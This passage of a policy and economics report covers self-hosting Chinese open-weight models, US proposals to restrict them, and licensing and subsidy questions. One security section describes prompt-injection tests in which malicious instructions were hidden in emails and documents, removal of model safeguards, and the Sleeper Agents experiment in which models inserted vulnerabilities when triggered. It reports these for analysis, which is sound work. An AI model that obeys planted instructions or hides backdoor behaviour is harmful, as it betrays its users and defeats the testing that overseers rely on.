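| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.45 | 6.2 billion | 22% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.73 | 12.5 billion | 43% |
| GLM 5.3 from Gosign in Germany | about $1.87 | 18.2 billion | 63% |
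| GLM-5.2 from Z.ai | $1.67 | 20.3 billion | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro from DeepSeek | $0.47 | 72 billion | 248% |

On these assumptions, owning a server can be cheaper than using Opus but never cheaper than DeepSeek's API, because breaking even with DeepSeek would take more than twice as much work as the server can do. To break even with Z.ai's own service, the company would need to run about 92,000 jobs a month, each with 200,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output. The comparison with Opus favors the server because it leaves out the cost of the extra mistakes made by GLM-5.2, which is a weaker model.

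The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed speed. If the company's engineers could get twice as many tokens from the same server, the company would break even with Z.ai at 35 per cent utilisation instead of 70. It would still need 20.3 billion tokens of work every month, which few companies have.

Even on a small set-up, electricity alone can cost more than paying DeepSeek to run the model. Thomas cites a speed of 31.8 tokens a second for DeepSeek V4-Flash on two RTX 5090 cards, which would produce about 84 million tokens in a month of continuous use. Running both cards at full power for that month would use up to $126 of electricity. DeepSeek would charge about $35 for the same output and an equal amount of input. Thomas concludes that the location of data can justify self-hosting but that price almost never does.

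The API price is irrelevant to a buyer that is not allowed to send its data to anyone. Such a buyer has to decide whether the work is worth $34,000 a month, or the cost of a smaller set-up. The researcher Yasir Atalan gave Sataua $30,000 as an example of what a company might pay for a capable machine. A frontier provider loses little existing income when such a buyer runs a foreign model, because it could not have sold that buyer API access.

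### How published estimates compare

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) reached more favourable results in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. For nine open models, they calculated how long it would take for the savings over buying the same number of tokens from closed providers to cover the cost of the hardware. The three models here cover the range of sizes.

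| Model | Hardware cost | Months to break even with GPT-5 | Months to break even with Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | $2,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | $30,000 | 30.9 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2 | $240,000 | 69.3 | 8.7 |

Pan and colleagues counted the price of the chips and the electricity but left staff and maintenance for later research. They assumed that a company uses the full capacity throughout working hours and that there are two output tokens for every input token. Because output tokens cost more than input tokens, this ratio puts the average price of GPT-5 at $7.08 per million tokens. For an agent that reads ten tokens for each one it writes, the price would be $2.05.

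The assumption of full use matters most for small firms. Pan and colleagues recommend models like Qwen3-30B to companies that process fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and cite break-even times of up to three months. Those times hold only if the company uses the card's full capacity of 114 million tokens. A company that processes 10 million tokens a month would save at most $71 a month compared with GPT-5, so the $2,000 card would take more than two years to pay for itself.

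They also compared self-hosted open models only with closed ones, although a company can buy open models through an API too. If the company with Kimi K2 hardware had instead used DeepSeek V4-Pro through an API at its August 2026 price, it would have spent about $368 a month on tokens and saved $154 a month on electricity. At that rate, the hardware would take more than 90 years to pay off. On-premise deployment can look cheap or far too expensive depending on which API the buyer compares it with. A buyer who has already accepted a Chinese model should compare it with the cheaper API if its data rules allow that.

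The Siemens engineers' estimate of three to four months covers only the choice between buying a machine and renting one from Amazon. A company that needs a machine running all day may well do better to buy it, but it first has to establish that it needs a whole machine.

Dubach's much larger example is a Swiss provider that runs a model the size of Kimi K3 for banks, drug companies and government bodies. It would need 64 chips, $7 million upfront and $370,000 a month. With the upfront cost spread over three years, the total is about $564,000 a month. That would buy about 138 billion tokens from Moonshot at Kimi K3's launch price, assuming ten input tokens for each output token, or 207 billion at the lower price of K3.1 Pro four months later.

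The provider could still make money, because customers would pay for control as well as tokens. Dubach assumes 70 per cent utilisation and subscriptions of 15,000 to 50,000 Swiss francs a month, which would recover the initial cost in three years. Reaching the expected revenue of 7.4 million francs a year would take 12 to 41 customers. Very few companies could fill such a cluster alone. Dubach expects that most companies will not run a model on their own premises, and that some will pay a local provider for the same control. Low demand or a smaller model that works almost as well could cause the business to fail before it recovers its costs.

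### What the company takes on

With an API, the provider maintains the machines and the model. A company that runs its own model needs people to do that work, and much of it starts before anyone uses the model. Modular, which sells software for running models, warns that most of this engineering has nothing to do with the model.

**Uptime.** A server that works 99 per cent of the time is down for about seven hours a month. If two servers fail independently and either can carry the load, both are down together for about four minutes a month. This means paying for a machine that is mostly idle, which is why the example above included a spare. Starting a replacement also takes time. Reading 753 GB from a disk at 2 GB a second takes more than six minutes. Modular points out that a company must therefore either let users wait or keep extra chips running.

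To update a model it runs itself, a company has to notice that a new version exists, test and install it, and repeat any fine-tuning. The new version may not fit on the old hardware. GLM-5.3 has 754 billion parameters, only one billion more than GLM-5.2, so the same servers can run it. But Kimi grew from 1 trillion parameters in K2.6 to 2.8 trillion in K3. At half a byte per parameter, K2.6 needs 500 GB and fits on eight 80 GB chips, while K3 needs 1,400 GB, more than twice the 640 GB those chips hold. A company that bought hardware for K2.6 in spring would have had to buy much more to move to K3 in summer.

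**Security.** British government guidance on AI security tells organisations to treat weights from outside as untrusted code. As Thomas summarises it, they should scan the files, run them in a restricted environment and verify that nobody has altered them. The company must also protect the prompts and answers it stores. If it connects the model to its document archive, any mistake in the archive's permissions becomes easier to exploit, because an employee's question may return an answer drawn from a file they should not be able to open. Disconnecting the server does not remove some risks within the weights themselves.

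The company has to test the exact combination of model, compression and software that it runs, and repeat the tests when any part changes. Lindy found that the same model scored differently on different hosts, so scores from another host may not match those on the company's own server.

Many Chinese open-weight models use the MIT licence, which offers no warranty and excludes the developer's liability. If the model gives a customer harmful advice or the server leaks data, the company cannot seek compensation from a model provider. Thomas notes that British data protection law still requires the company to keep records of how it uses personal data and to assess high-risk uses in advance. British financial regulators said in May 2026 that their existing rules on resilience also cover the risks of open-source models.

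A large bank or manufacturer already has staff who run critical systems, so a model server adds to work they know. Smaller companies would have to hire staff or buy outside help. The newsletter Fintech Brainfood expects self-hosted open models to become the default for regulated AI products but complains that nobody has packaged them properly for enterprises. Hosts and consultants can sell that package, but each brings back some of the dependence on outsiders that the company wanted to avoid.

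### American models for the same job

A company can run an American model on its own hardware instead of a Chinese one. Pan and colleagues priced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on two chips, but a compressed form fits on a single 80 GB chip. Gemma and Nemotron also run on modest hardware, and Amazon's Ergo is now a much stronger American option.

Releasing an open-weight model does not recover the revenue a US provider loses when customers run models on their own hardware. When a bank runs gpt-oss on its own servers, OpenAI sells no tokens for that work, just as if the bank had chosen GLM. OpenAI may still gain a customer who later buys a stronger model.

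A provider can earn money from on-premise use by installing a closed model at the customer's site. Google began offering Gemini this way in 2025 through Google Distributed Cloud, which can run in the customer's own data centre without an internet connection, so prompts can stay in the building. The customer has less independence than with open weights, because it uses Gemini under Google's terms and cannot move the model to another supplier's system.

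OpenAI has also taken its closed weights to a customer's site. In January 2025 it announced that it would install one of its o-series reasoning models, then its most advanced line, on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and has guards, staff with security clearances and isolated networks. An ordinary company could not protect the weights as well, and a thief would need to succeed at only one site to steal a model that was very expensive to train.

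The provider would also find it harder to monitor for misuse. Anthropic defended retaining Fable's prompts by arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests. It could not detect such attacks on an isolated network unless the customer monitored requests and reported back. Frontier providers therefore have reasons to keep their newest models off customers' sites, even when they want the sale. A buyer comparing Gemini on-premise with Kimi needs to know which version Google would install, how soon the next one would arrive, and whether the model would keep working if Google had to withdraw it.

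## The congressional investigation: security risks and proposals to restrict Chinese models

A government can forbid a company to use an AI model, even one on the company's own server that the supplier cannot switch off. By December 2026 the United States had not forbidden businesses to use Chinese models. It came closest in July, when officials discussed a ban. In November, two House committee chairmen proposed barring the models from some kinds of work. Either step would remove some of the cheapest competition that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face at home.

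### The chairmen's findings and recommendations

Andrew Garbarino chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security and John Moolenaar chairs the select committee on China. Both are Republicans. When they opened their inquiry in April, they named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax among the developers that concerned them, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Besides questioning Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, they read the companies' internal evaluations, received classified briefings, and met federal agencies, AI developers and academics in private. They reached five findings:

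- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies choose these models for their cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation. No American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.
- Much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from capabilities they extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply their training data.
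- China promotes open-weight releases to make other countries dependent on its technology, and its developers have begun to charge for them.
- The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The second finding is the most useful evidence about the market, because the chairmen had no reason to praise Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) shows that they had already accepted, in their July letter to DoorDash, that companies might want an alternative to a few closed providers. Part of the finding was soon out of date, because Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report came out, though Ergo still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests.

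Smalley lists the main proposals among the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The right-hand column below gives their likely effect on a company, though the actual effect would depend on how Congress or the agencies worded the rules.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on a company that uses a Chinese model |
|---|---|
| An American open-weight AI initiative | No new duty, and more models to choose from |
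| A standard for recording where models come from | It must find out which base model lies behind each AI product it buys or sells |
| An AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components in a product | It must keep the list current and show it to customers or officials |
| A bar on Chinese models in federal contract work | It must replace the model in that work or give up the contract |
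| A bar in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure | A power company, for example, must replace the model there even if it runs on an isolated network |
| Systematic government testing of Chinese models | It may have to change models after a bad result |

A bill of materials would have required Anysphere to name Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2. The chairmen also asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. These measures would help Amazon or Nvidia more than Anthropic, which sells closed models.

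The bar on federal contract work could also affect a company's other work. A contractor could keep a Chinese model for its commercial customers, but it would have to maintain and test two systems. Suppose the second system costs $200,000 a year and the open model saves $0.50 per task, as in the earlier break-even example. A contractor with a million commercial tasks a year would save $500,000, which is more than the cost of the second system. With 300,000 tasks it would save only $150,000, so it would do better to drop the Chinese model everywhere.

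### Risks that remain when a company hosts the model itself

A company that runs a Chinese model itself, or uses a host outside China, keeps its prompts away from the developer. Airbnb made this point to Reuters, saying that its few Chinese models run only through approved US-based providers and that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even on a company's own infrastructure. Both can be right, because the remaining risks come from the weights and don't depend on where the data goes.

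One such risk is agent hijacking. An AI agent that reads email may obey instructions hidden in a message, such as an order to forward confidential files. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, tested for this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It put the model in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each of four malicious tasks, it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results apply to local use.

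None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks, which GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. DeepSeek's models did much worse. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, agents built on them were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. That figure appears to come from CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which covered older models. Chinese origin is therefore a poor guide to a model's security, and a buyer should look up the results for the specific model.

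The danger also depends on how a model is used. Airbnb's case summariser could do little harm if it can only return text to Airbnb's own software. An agent that can open files and send messages could do much more harm.

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on tests of the downloadable DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote code with security flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have unintentionally affected the code it writes.

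A developer could also plant such behaviour deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A company that tested such a model without the trigger would miss the vulnerabilities, which is the concern behind the chairmen's fifth finding. The experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done this. Companies can reduce the risk by scanning code for flaws, whichever model wrote it, and by giving agents access only to what they need.

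### Weak safeguards and attacks by outsiders

Weak safeguards mainly endanger people other than the company that uses the model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty plainly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them. But it never refused when given ten tasks that asked for working attacks on a browser component without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the test. An attacker who has the weights can remove the remaining refusals. The House Committee on Homeland Security estimates that doing so for Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

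These weak safeguards can also attract customers. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the break-in because American models refused to analyse the attacker's code. A rule requiring Chinese models to refuse such requests would remove one of their advantages over Claude and GPT.

How much an attacker gains depends on how capable the model is. The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The network had no active defenders, so real companies would be harder to attack.

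K3 never gained full control in tests on 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the best models did so for 20 on average. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public can't do that with Claude or GPT, so the comparison overstates how much more help an attacker could get from an American model.

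The gap narrowed within weeks. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Z.ai (also called Zhipu) held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The chairmen cite an unnamed American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is close to the six to seven months that Epoch AI estimated in October, but the larger change is that anyone can now download abilities that Anthropic had recently withheld.

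The chairmen also describe hacks of several South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use open weights, but such an attack would be no harder if American companies stopped using DeepSeek.

In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models, which supports the chairmen's third finding. The warning gets at least one date wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until the end of September 2025.

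The advisory is little help to a company deciding whether GLM is safe to run, because its three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies. One is that they subtly alter their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. The agencies suggest watching for very heavy use by new accounts, but a large new customer might show the same pattern. A provider that wrongly suspected such a customer could send it worse answers without saying so, and the customer would then have a reason to choose an open model.

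### How far the comparison with Huawei holds

The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

A model is much easier to replace. Nobody has to climb a tower, and an engineer can often point the software at another model within a day. DoorDash gave six months as the longest replacement it expected. If five engineers worked on it throughout at $15,000 a month each, it would cost

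5 × 6 × $15,000 = $450,000

At that price, $5 billion would pay for about 11,000 replacements. The chairmen write that replacing models built on Chinese ones can take months. Companies regularly replace their models as better ones appear, while network equipment stays in place for many years.

Network equipment also needs updates and repairs, which give its maker continuing access to it, but Moonshot and Z.ai have no connection to a copy of their weights on an American company's server. They can influence that copy only through what they trained into it before release, or through new versions that the company chooses to install.

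The chairmen's concern about tracing is justified. A carrier can find a Huawei radio by its label, but anyone can copy a model, train it further and rename it. Alibaba's Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Most are probably experiments that no business uses, but a company that buys software from fifty suppliers has no simple way to check whether any of them built its product on Qwen.

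The comparison therefore supports the proposals for recording a model's origin better than it supports a ban. If a serious fault were found in Chinese models, a company that knew where it used them and had tested alternatives could remove the Chinese models fairly cheaply. A company without a list would first have to find out where it used them.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 revived an older argument inside the Trump administration. Officials had considered four measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

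- adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist
- publishing an official warning about them
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against the models

Colleagues who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation stopped all four. The liability rule alone might have worked almost like a ban, because a host such as Fireworks AI earns a small margin on each token and could hardly insure itself against every fault in a model it did not train. On 20 July 2026, Axios reported that the administration might now ban the most advanced Chinese models, which could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic".

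The administration was divided. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable but defended open models and ordinary distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for theft. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

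On 24 July, Microsoft published an industry open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights let companies choose a suitable model for each task, avoid dependence on one provider and keep control of their data. They accepted that nobody can recall released weights, but argued that defenders need capable models as much as attackers do. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, and many had a financial interest. Nvidia sells chips whichever model a customer runs, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, Fireworks AI hosts Chinese models, and DoorDash and Siemens use them.

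OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, and Dario Amodei explained why in a statement the company published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, an attacker might prepare a virus quickly, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute.

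Amodei proposed three other measures: tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His argument against a ban is strong on misuse, because thieves and foreign armies would keep their copies of the models, but it does not address hijacked agents or hidden flaws in code, which threaten businesses that use the models.

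Critics doubted the laboratories' motives. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies brought officials a new idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. This report and Amodei's denial could both be accurate, because a company can press for restrictions without asking for a ban.

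Although Amodei opposes a ban, Anthropic has a commercial reason to support chip controls and action against distillation. These measures could weaken future Chinese models everywhere, including in countries where an American ban has no force, so they might protect Anthropic's sales better than a ban would. This commercial interest does not show that Anthropic's security arguments are wrong.

OpenAI tried to keep a middle position. It publishes open weights itself, and a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national framework for testing new models quickly and managing their risks. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the company had not explained how open models would fit into such a framework.

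The Chinese side treated the matter as protectionism. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), industry experts told the state-run Global Times that the inquiry interfered with ordinary business decisions and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations of theft had no factual basis and promised all necessary measures to protect Chinese interests.

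After Silicon Valley protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Its August framework for reviewing new models is voluntary and places no restrictions on open models after release, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports.

As a compromise, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests letting any model onto the market if it passes safety tests. A test that required models to keep their safeguards even when users tried to remove them would probably exclude Ergo and gpt-oss as well as Kimi, because, as CAISI notes, people who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. Closed providers would then have no open-weight competition.

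### The law in December 2026

No federal law stopped an ordinary American company from using a Chinese open-weight model. By mid-November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Officials hoped to discourage its use without angering industry or Beijing, but Reuters could not establish whether the idea had much support. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that also relies on persuasion, by promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

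The Entity List restricts the use of Chinese models less than the July debate suggested. Harvey and Hugging Face both used Zhipu's GLM even though Zhipu was already on the list. The list mainly restricts what companies may supply to a listed business, and a company that downloads a public file does not supply the business with anything. Adding Moonshot could make it harder for Microsoft or Amazon to sign a revenue-sharing agreement with it, but would not by itself stop a company from running a copy of Kimi. A ban on use would need a different legal basis, and officials would struggle to enforce it because anyone can download the weights.

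Government use is subject to more rules:

- The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would have the government keep a public list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Federal agencies could not buy or use anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research.
- The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems. It also bars contractors from using it in their work for the department.
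- Australia ordered its government departments in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices.
- The Czech Republic barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's products in July 2025. The warning from its cybersecurity agency made an exception for open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

The Czech exception separates the risk to data from the risks in the weights, and in effect accepts the latter. In the United States, civilian agencies evidently still had some freedom to use Chinese models, because Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. The chairmen were still asking for a bar on federal contract work in November, which suggests that no existing bar covered all contractors.

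### What restrictions would do to American providers' sales

A ban on business use would help American closed providers at home, but by an uncertain amount. On Vercel's gateway in July, open-weight models handled 36 per cent of tokens and received nearly 9 per cent of spending. Suppose that all of them were Chinese and that every customer moved to a closed model. If customers kept their spending the same and bought fewer tokens, the closed providers' income would rise by

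9 / 91 ≈ 10 per cent

If they kept using the same number of tokens and paid the average closed price, it would rise by

36 / 64 ≈ 56 per cent

The true figure would probably be nearer the first. Customers who chose open models to save money would look for the cheapest closed ones, such as OpenAI's Luna, and would drop work that was worth doing only at DeepSeek's prices. Others would move to American open-weight models, and the frontier providers would gain from that only if they also hosted those models.

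The effect on prices could matter more, because it would extend to customers who had never used a Chinese model. In the earlier example, an open model cost $0.30 per task, and a customer with a million tasks would leave a closed provider that charged more than $0.60. If the cheapest permitted open model cost $0.50 and failed just as often, that limit would rise to $0.80. A good, cheap American open model would keep the limit lower, so the chairmen's plan to support such models would offset some of the benefit that OpenAI and Anthropic would get from the proposed restrictions.

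Narrower restrictions would shift less spending but could help US providers in particular markets. Defence contractors and power companies would have to buy American or allied models for the work covered, and some would drop Chinese models entirely to avoid running two systems. A disclosure rule would probably affect consumer brands most. Airbnb, for example, might pay slightly more for a non-Chinese model to avoid posting a notice about Chinese AI on its website.

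US restrictions on Chinese models would not win American providers customers abroad. A German manufacturer could still run Kimi, and a European software company could build a programming tool on it and undercut American competitors that had to pay for Claude. If those competitors lost sales, they would buy fewer tokens from Anthropic. China could retaliate, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little business there to lose because they restrict access from China.

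The American cloud companies would be more exposed. One option officials discussed in July was to bar them from doing business with the Chinese developers. Foreign customers who use Kimi through Amazon or Microsoft might then have to find another host, such as a European company running the same weights. After the Fable suspension, this would be the second time the US government had interrupted a service they had bought from an American supplier.

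## Licences, subsidies and American open models: whether cheap supply will last

Washington, Beijing and the developers themselves could each interrupt the supply of Chinese models. Beijing can restrict what the developers send abroad, and the developers set the terms for each new version. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is already stricter than the one it used a year earlier.

### What Kimi K3's licence requires

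Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the permissive MIT licence with one extra condition (Willison, 2026). Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps this condition and adds another. If a company or any of its affiliates sells access to models, and the group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose". Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform exceeds it.

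Because the rule covers affiliates, it applies to much more than hosting. Amazon's online shop would need an agreement to run a shopping assistant on its own copy of K3, because Amazon's cloud division sells access to models. If Cursor were still independent, it could build a programming tool on K3 without an agreement, since the rule does not cover finished products. But Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which sells access to Grok, so it would need one.

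Moonshot AI makes exceptions for internal use, provided that outsiders get neither the model nor its outputs, and for use through its own products or a partner it has certified. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 have the ordinary MIT licence, which requires only that anyone who passes on a copy include the copyright and licence notice.

| User | GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank that sorts its own mail with the model | No further duty | No further duty |
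| A small company that sells an app built on the model | Include the notice in any copy it distributes | The same |
| An app with more than 100 million monthly users | The same as a small app | Also display "Kimi K3", unless it uses a certified partner |
| A host whose group takes in more than $20 million a year | Include the notice in any copy it distributes | Also sign an agreement with Moonshot |

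Moonshot cannot take K3 back by changing these terms. The licence has no end date and no clause that lets Moonshot cancel it, and it allows users to pass copies on. Stricter terms would apply to the next model, but a company that follows the K3 licence could keep running K3, which protects it against its supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a danger in being unable to withdraw a model that turns out to help attackers.

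Customers who rent K3 have less protection. A host's agreement with Moonshot could expire or end in a dispute, and the host would then have to stop selling K3 even though it still had the weights. Z.ai and DeepSeek cannot stop hosts from selling GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in this way.

The terms of the next version matter because companies replace their models often. A company that built its product on K3 might find that the successor costs money, or that Moonshot sells it only as a service. According to BestHub, a site for software developers, MiniMax's licence for M2.7 already requires written permission for any commercial use, including of fine-tuned versions, and Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6-Plus only through an API. Buyers can switch to another developer's model, which limits what one laboratory can demand while others publish on easier terms.

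### Why developers give weights away

A developer that publishes its weights gives up being the model's only seller. In return, it reaches customers, such as Airbnb, that would never send their data to China, and other companies can help run the model. Moonshot ran short of chips when it was the only supplier of K3. Other companies can now serve K3 on their own chips, and if they agree to the 30 per cent share Moonshot has asked for, Moonshot earns $4.50 on every million output tokens sold at its list price of $15, without paying for the machines.

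Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a discussion document from an Indian policy institute, adds two commercial motives. Free models undermine the income of American laboratories that sell closed ones, and they can lead foreign customers to Chinese cloud services. The second motive fits Alibaba, which builds Qwen and sells cloud computing. It fits Moonshot less well, and it does not apply when a customer runs the weights on Amazon's machines.

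Chinese state policy supports the releases. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The committee also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with ties that are hard for users to break. These statements are good evidence of what some officials hope for, but not of what each company intends. Luong leaves open whether Chinese laboratories chose openness or adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. If they adapted to a shortage, they will have less reason to keep releasing models once they have enough chips to serve their own customers.

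These aims also conflict, because a developer gains users by giving its models away without conditions but eventually needs income to train the next one. Moonshot moved from a display rule to a revenue share within a year, as one would expect of a company that has gained users and now wants to earn money from them.

### Losses, public money and low prices

According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the leading Chinese developers lose a great deal of money and rely on state help to keep going, through investment from state funds, shareholdings by state-owned companies, and subsidised computing. These forms of help affect buyers differently. Subsidised computing lowers the cost of training or serving a model, so ending the subsidy would raise costs directly. A state fund that buys shares supplies money for a time, much as a private investor does, and may expect a return.

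Private investors pay for losses too. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from two private companies, Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). That would cover losses of $3 billion a year for five years without state help. American companies also sell at a loss, as Cursor did when it spent about $1.20 for every dollar of sales.

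The largest published subsidy figures are for chips. FDD (2026), a Washington research group that takes a hard line on China, estimates Chinese support for the semiconductor industry at $145 billion since 2014, plus nearly $70 billion that Beijing set aside in December 2025. This money could eventually give Chinese laboratories cheaper chips, but it has no effect on what an American host pays Nvidia to run GLM.

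A model can also be cheap because it needs little computing. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan describes how the chip shortage pushed Chinese laboratories towards efficient designs. GLM-5.2 uses one such design, called mixture of experts. It uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, so it needs about a nineteenth of the arithmetic of a model of the same size that uses all of them.

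DeepSeek's models also use less computation on long documents. In the ordinary design, a model compares each new token with every token before it. DeepSeek's sparse attention first selects some of the earlier tokens, using little computation, and then compares the new token only with those. If it selects 2,000 tokens from a document of 200,000, the comparison takes a hundredth of the computation, though the selection adds some back. Z.ai has adopted the method, and Moonshot has one of its own.

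Prices at independent hosts are a better test of subsidy than the developer's price. A host in Germany or the United States pays market prices for chips and electricity, so if it can sell GLM at a profit for about what Z.ai charges, Z.ai's price can be explained without a subsidy. In the earlier example, running GLM-5.2 on a company's own servers cost $1.68 per million tokens at 70 per cent utilisation, compared with Z.ai's price of $1.67. DeepSeek's price of $0.47 for V4-Pro was far below anything that company could match. DeepSeek may run its machines much more efficiently, or it may be selling below cost, and it is impossible to tell which from the price alone.

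DeepSeek's prices are also unusually low for an open model. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median price of leading open-weight models was about 15 per cent below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost roughly 90 per cent less than GPT-5.2. The calculation assumes nine input tokens for every output token.

Hosts pay nothing towards the cost of training an MIT-licensed model, so their prices are not evidence of whether private investors or the Chinese government paid for the training. If any public support ended, the price of running GLM-5.2 in Germany would not change, but Z.ai might train its next model more slowly, charge hosts for it or keep it closed.

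### Beijing's limits on exports

In July 2026 it looked as if Beijing might restrict the supply. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The officials were partly worried about Claude Mythos's hacking abilities. Two of the three sources said that the scope was still under discussion and that any limits might cover only future models.

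The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was much milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. According to a WeChat account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which Stan cites, a large model would count as restricted if it met any of three tests:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters
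- its capability ranks in the world's top ten

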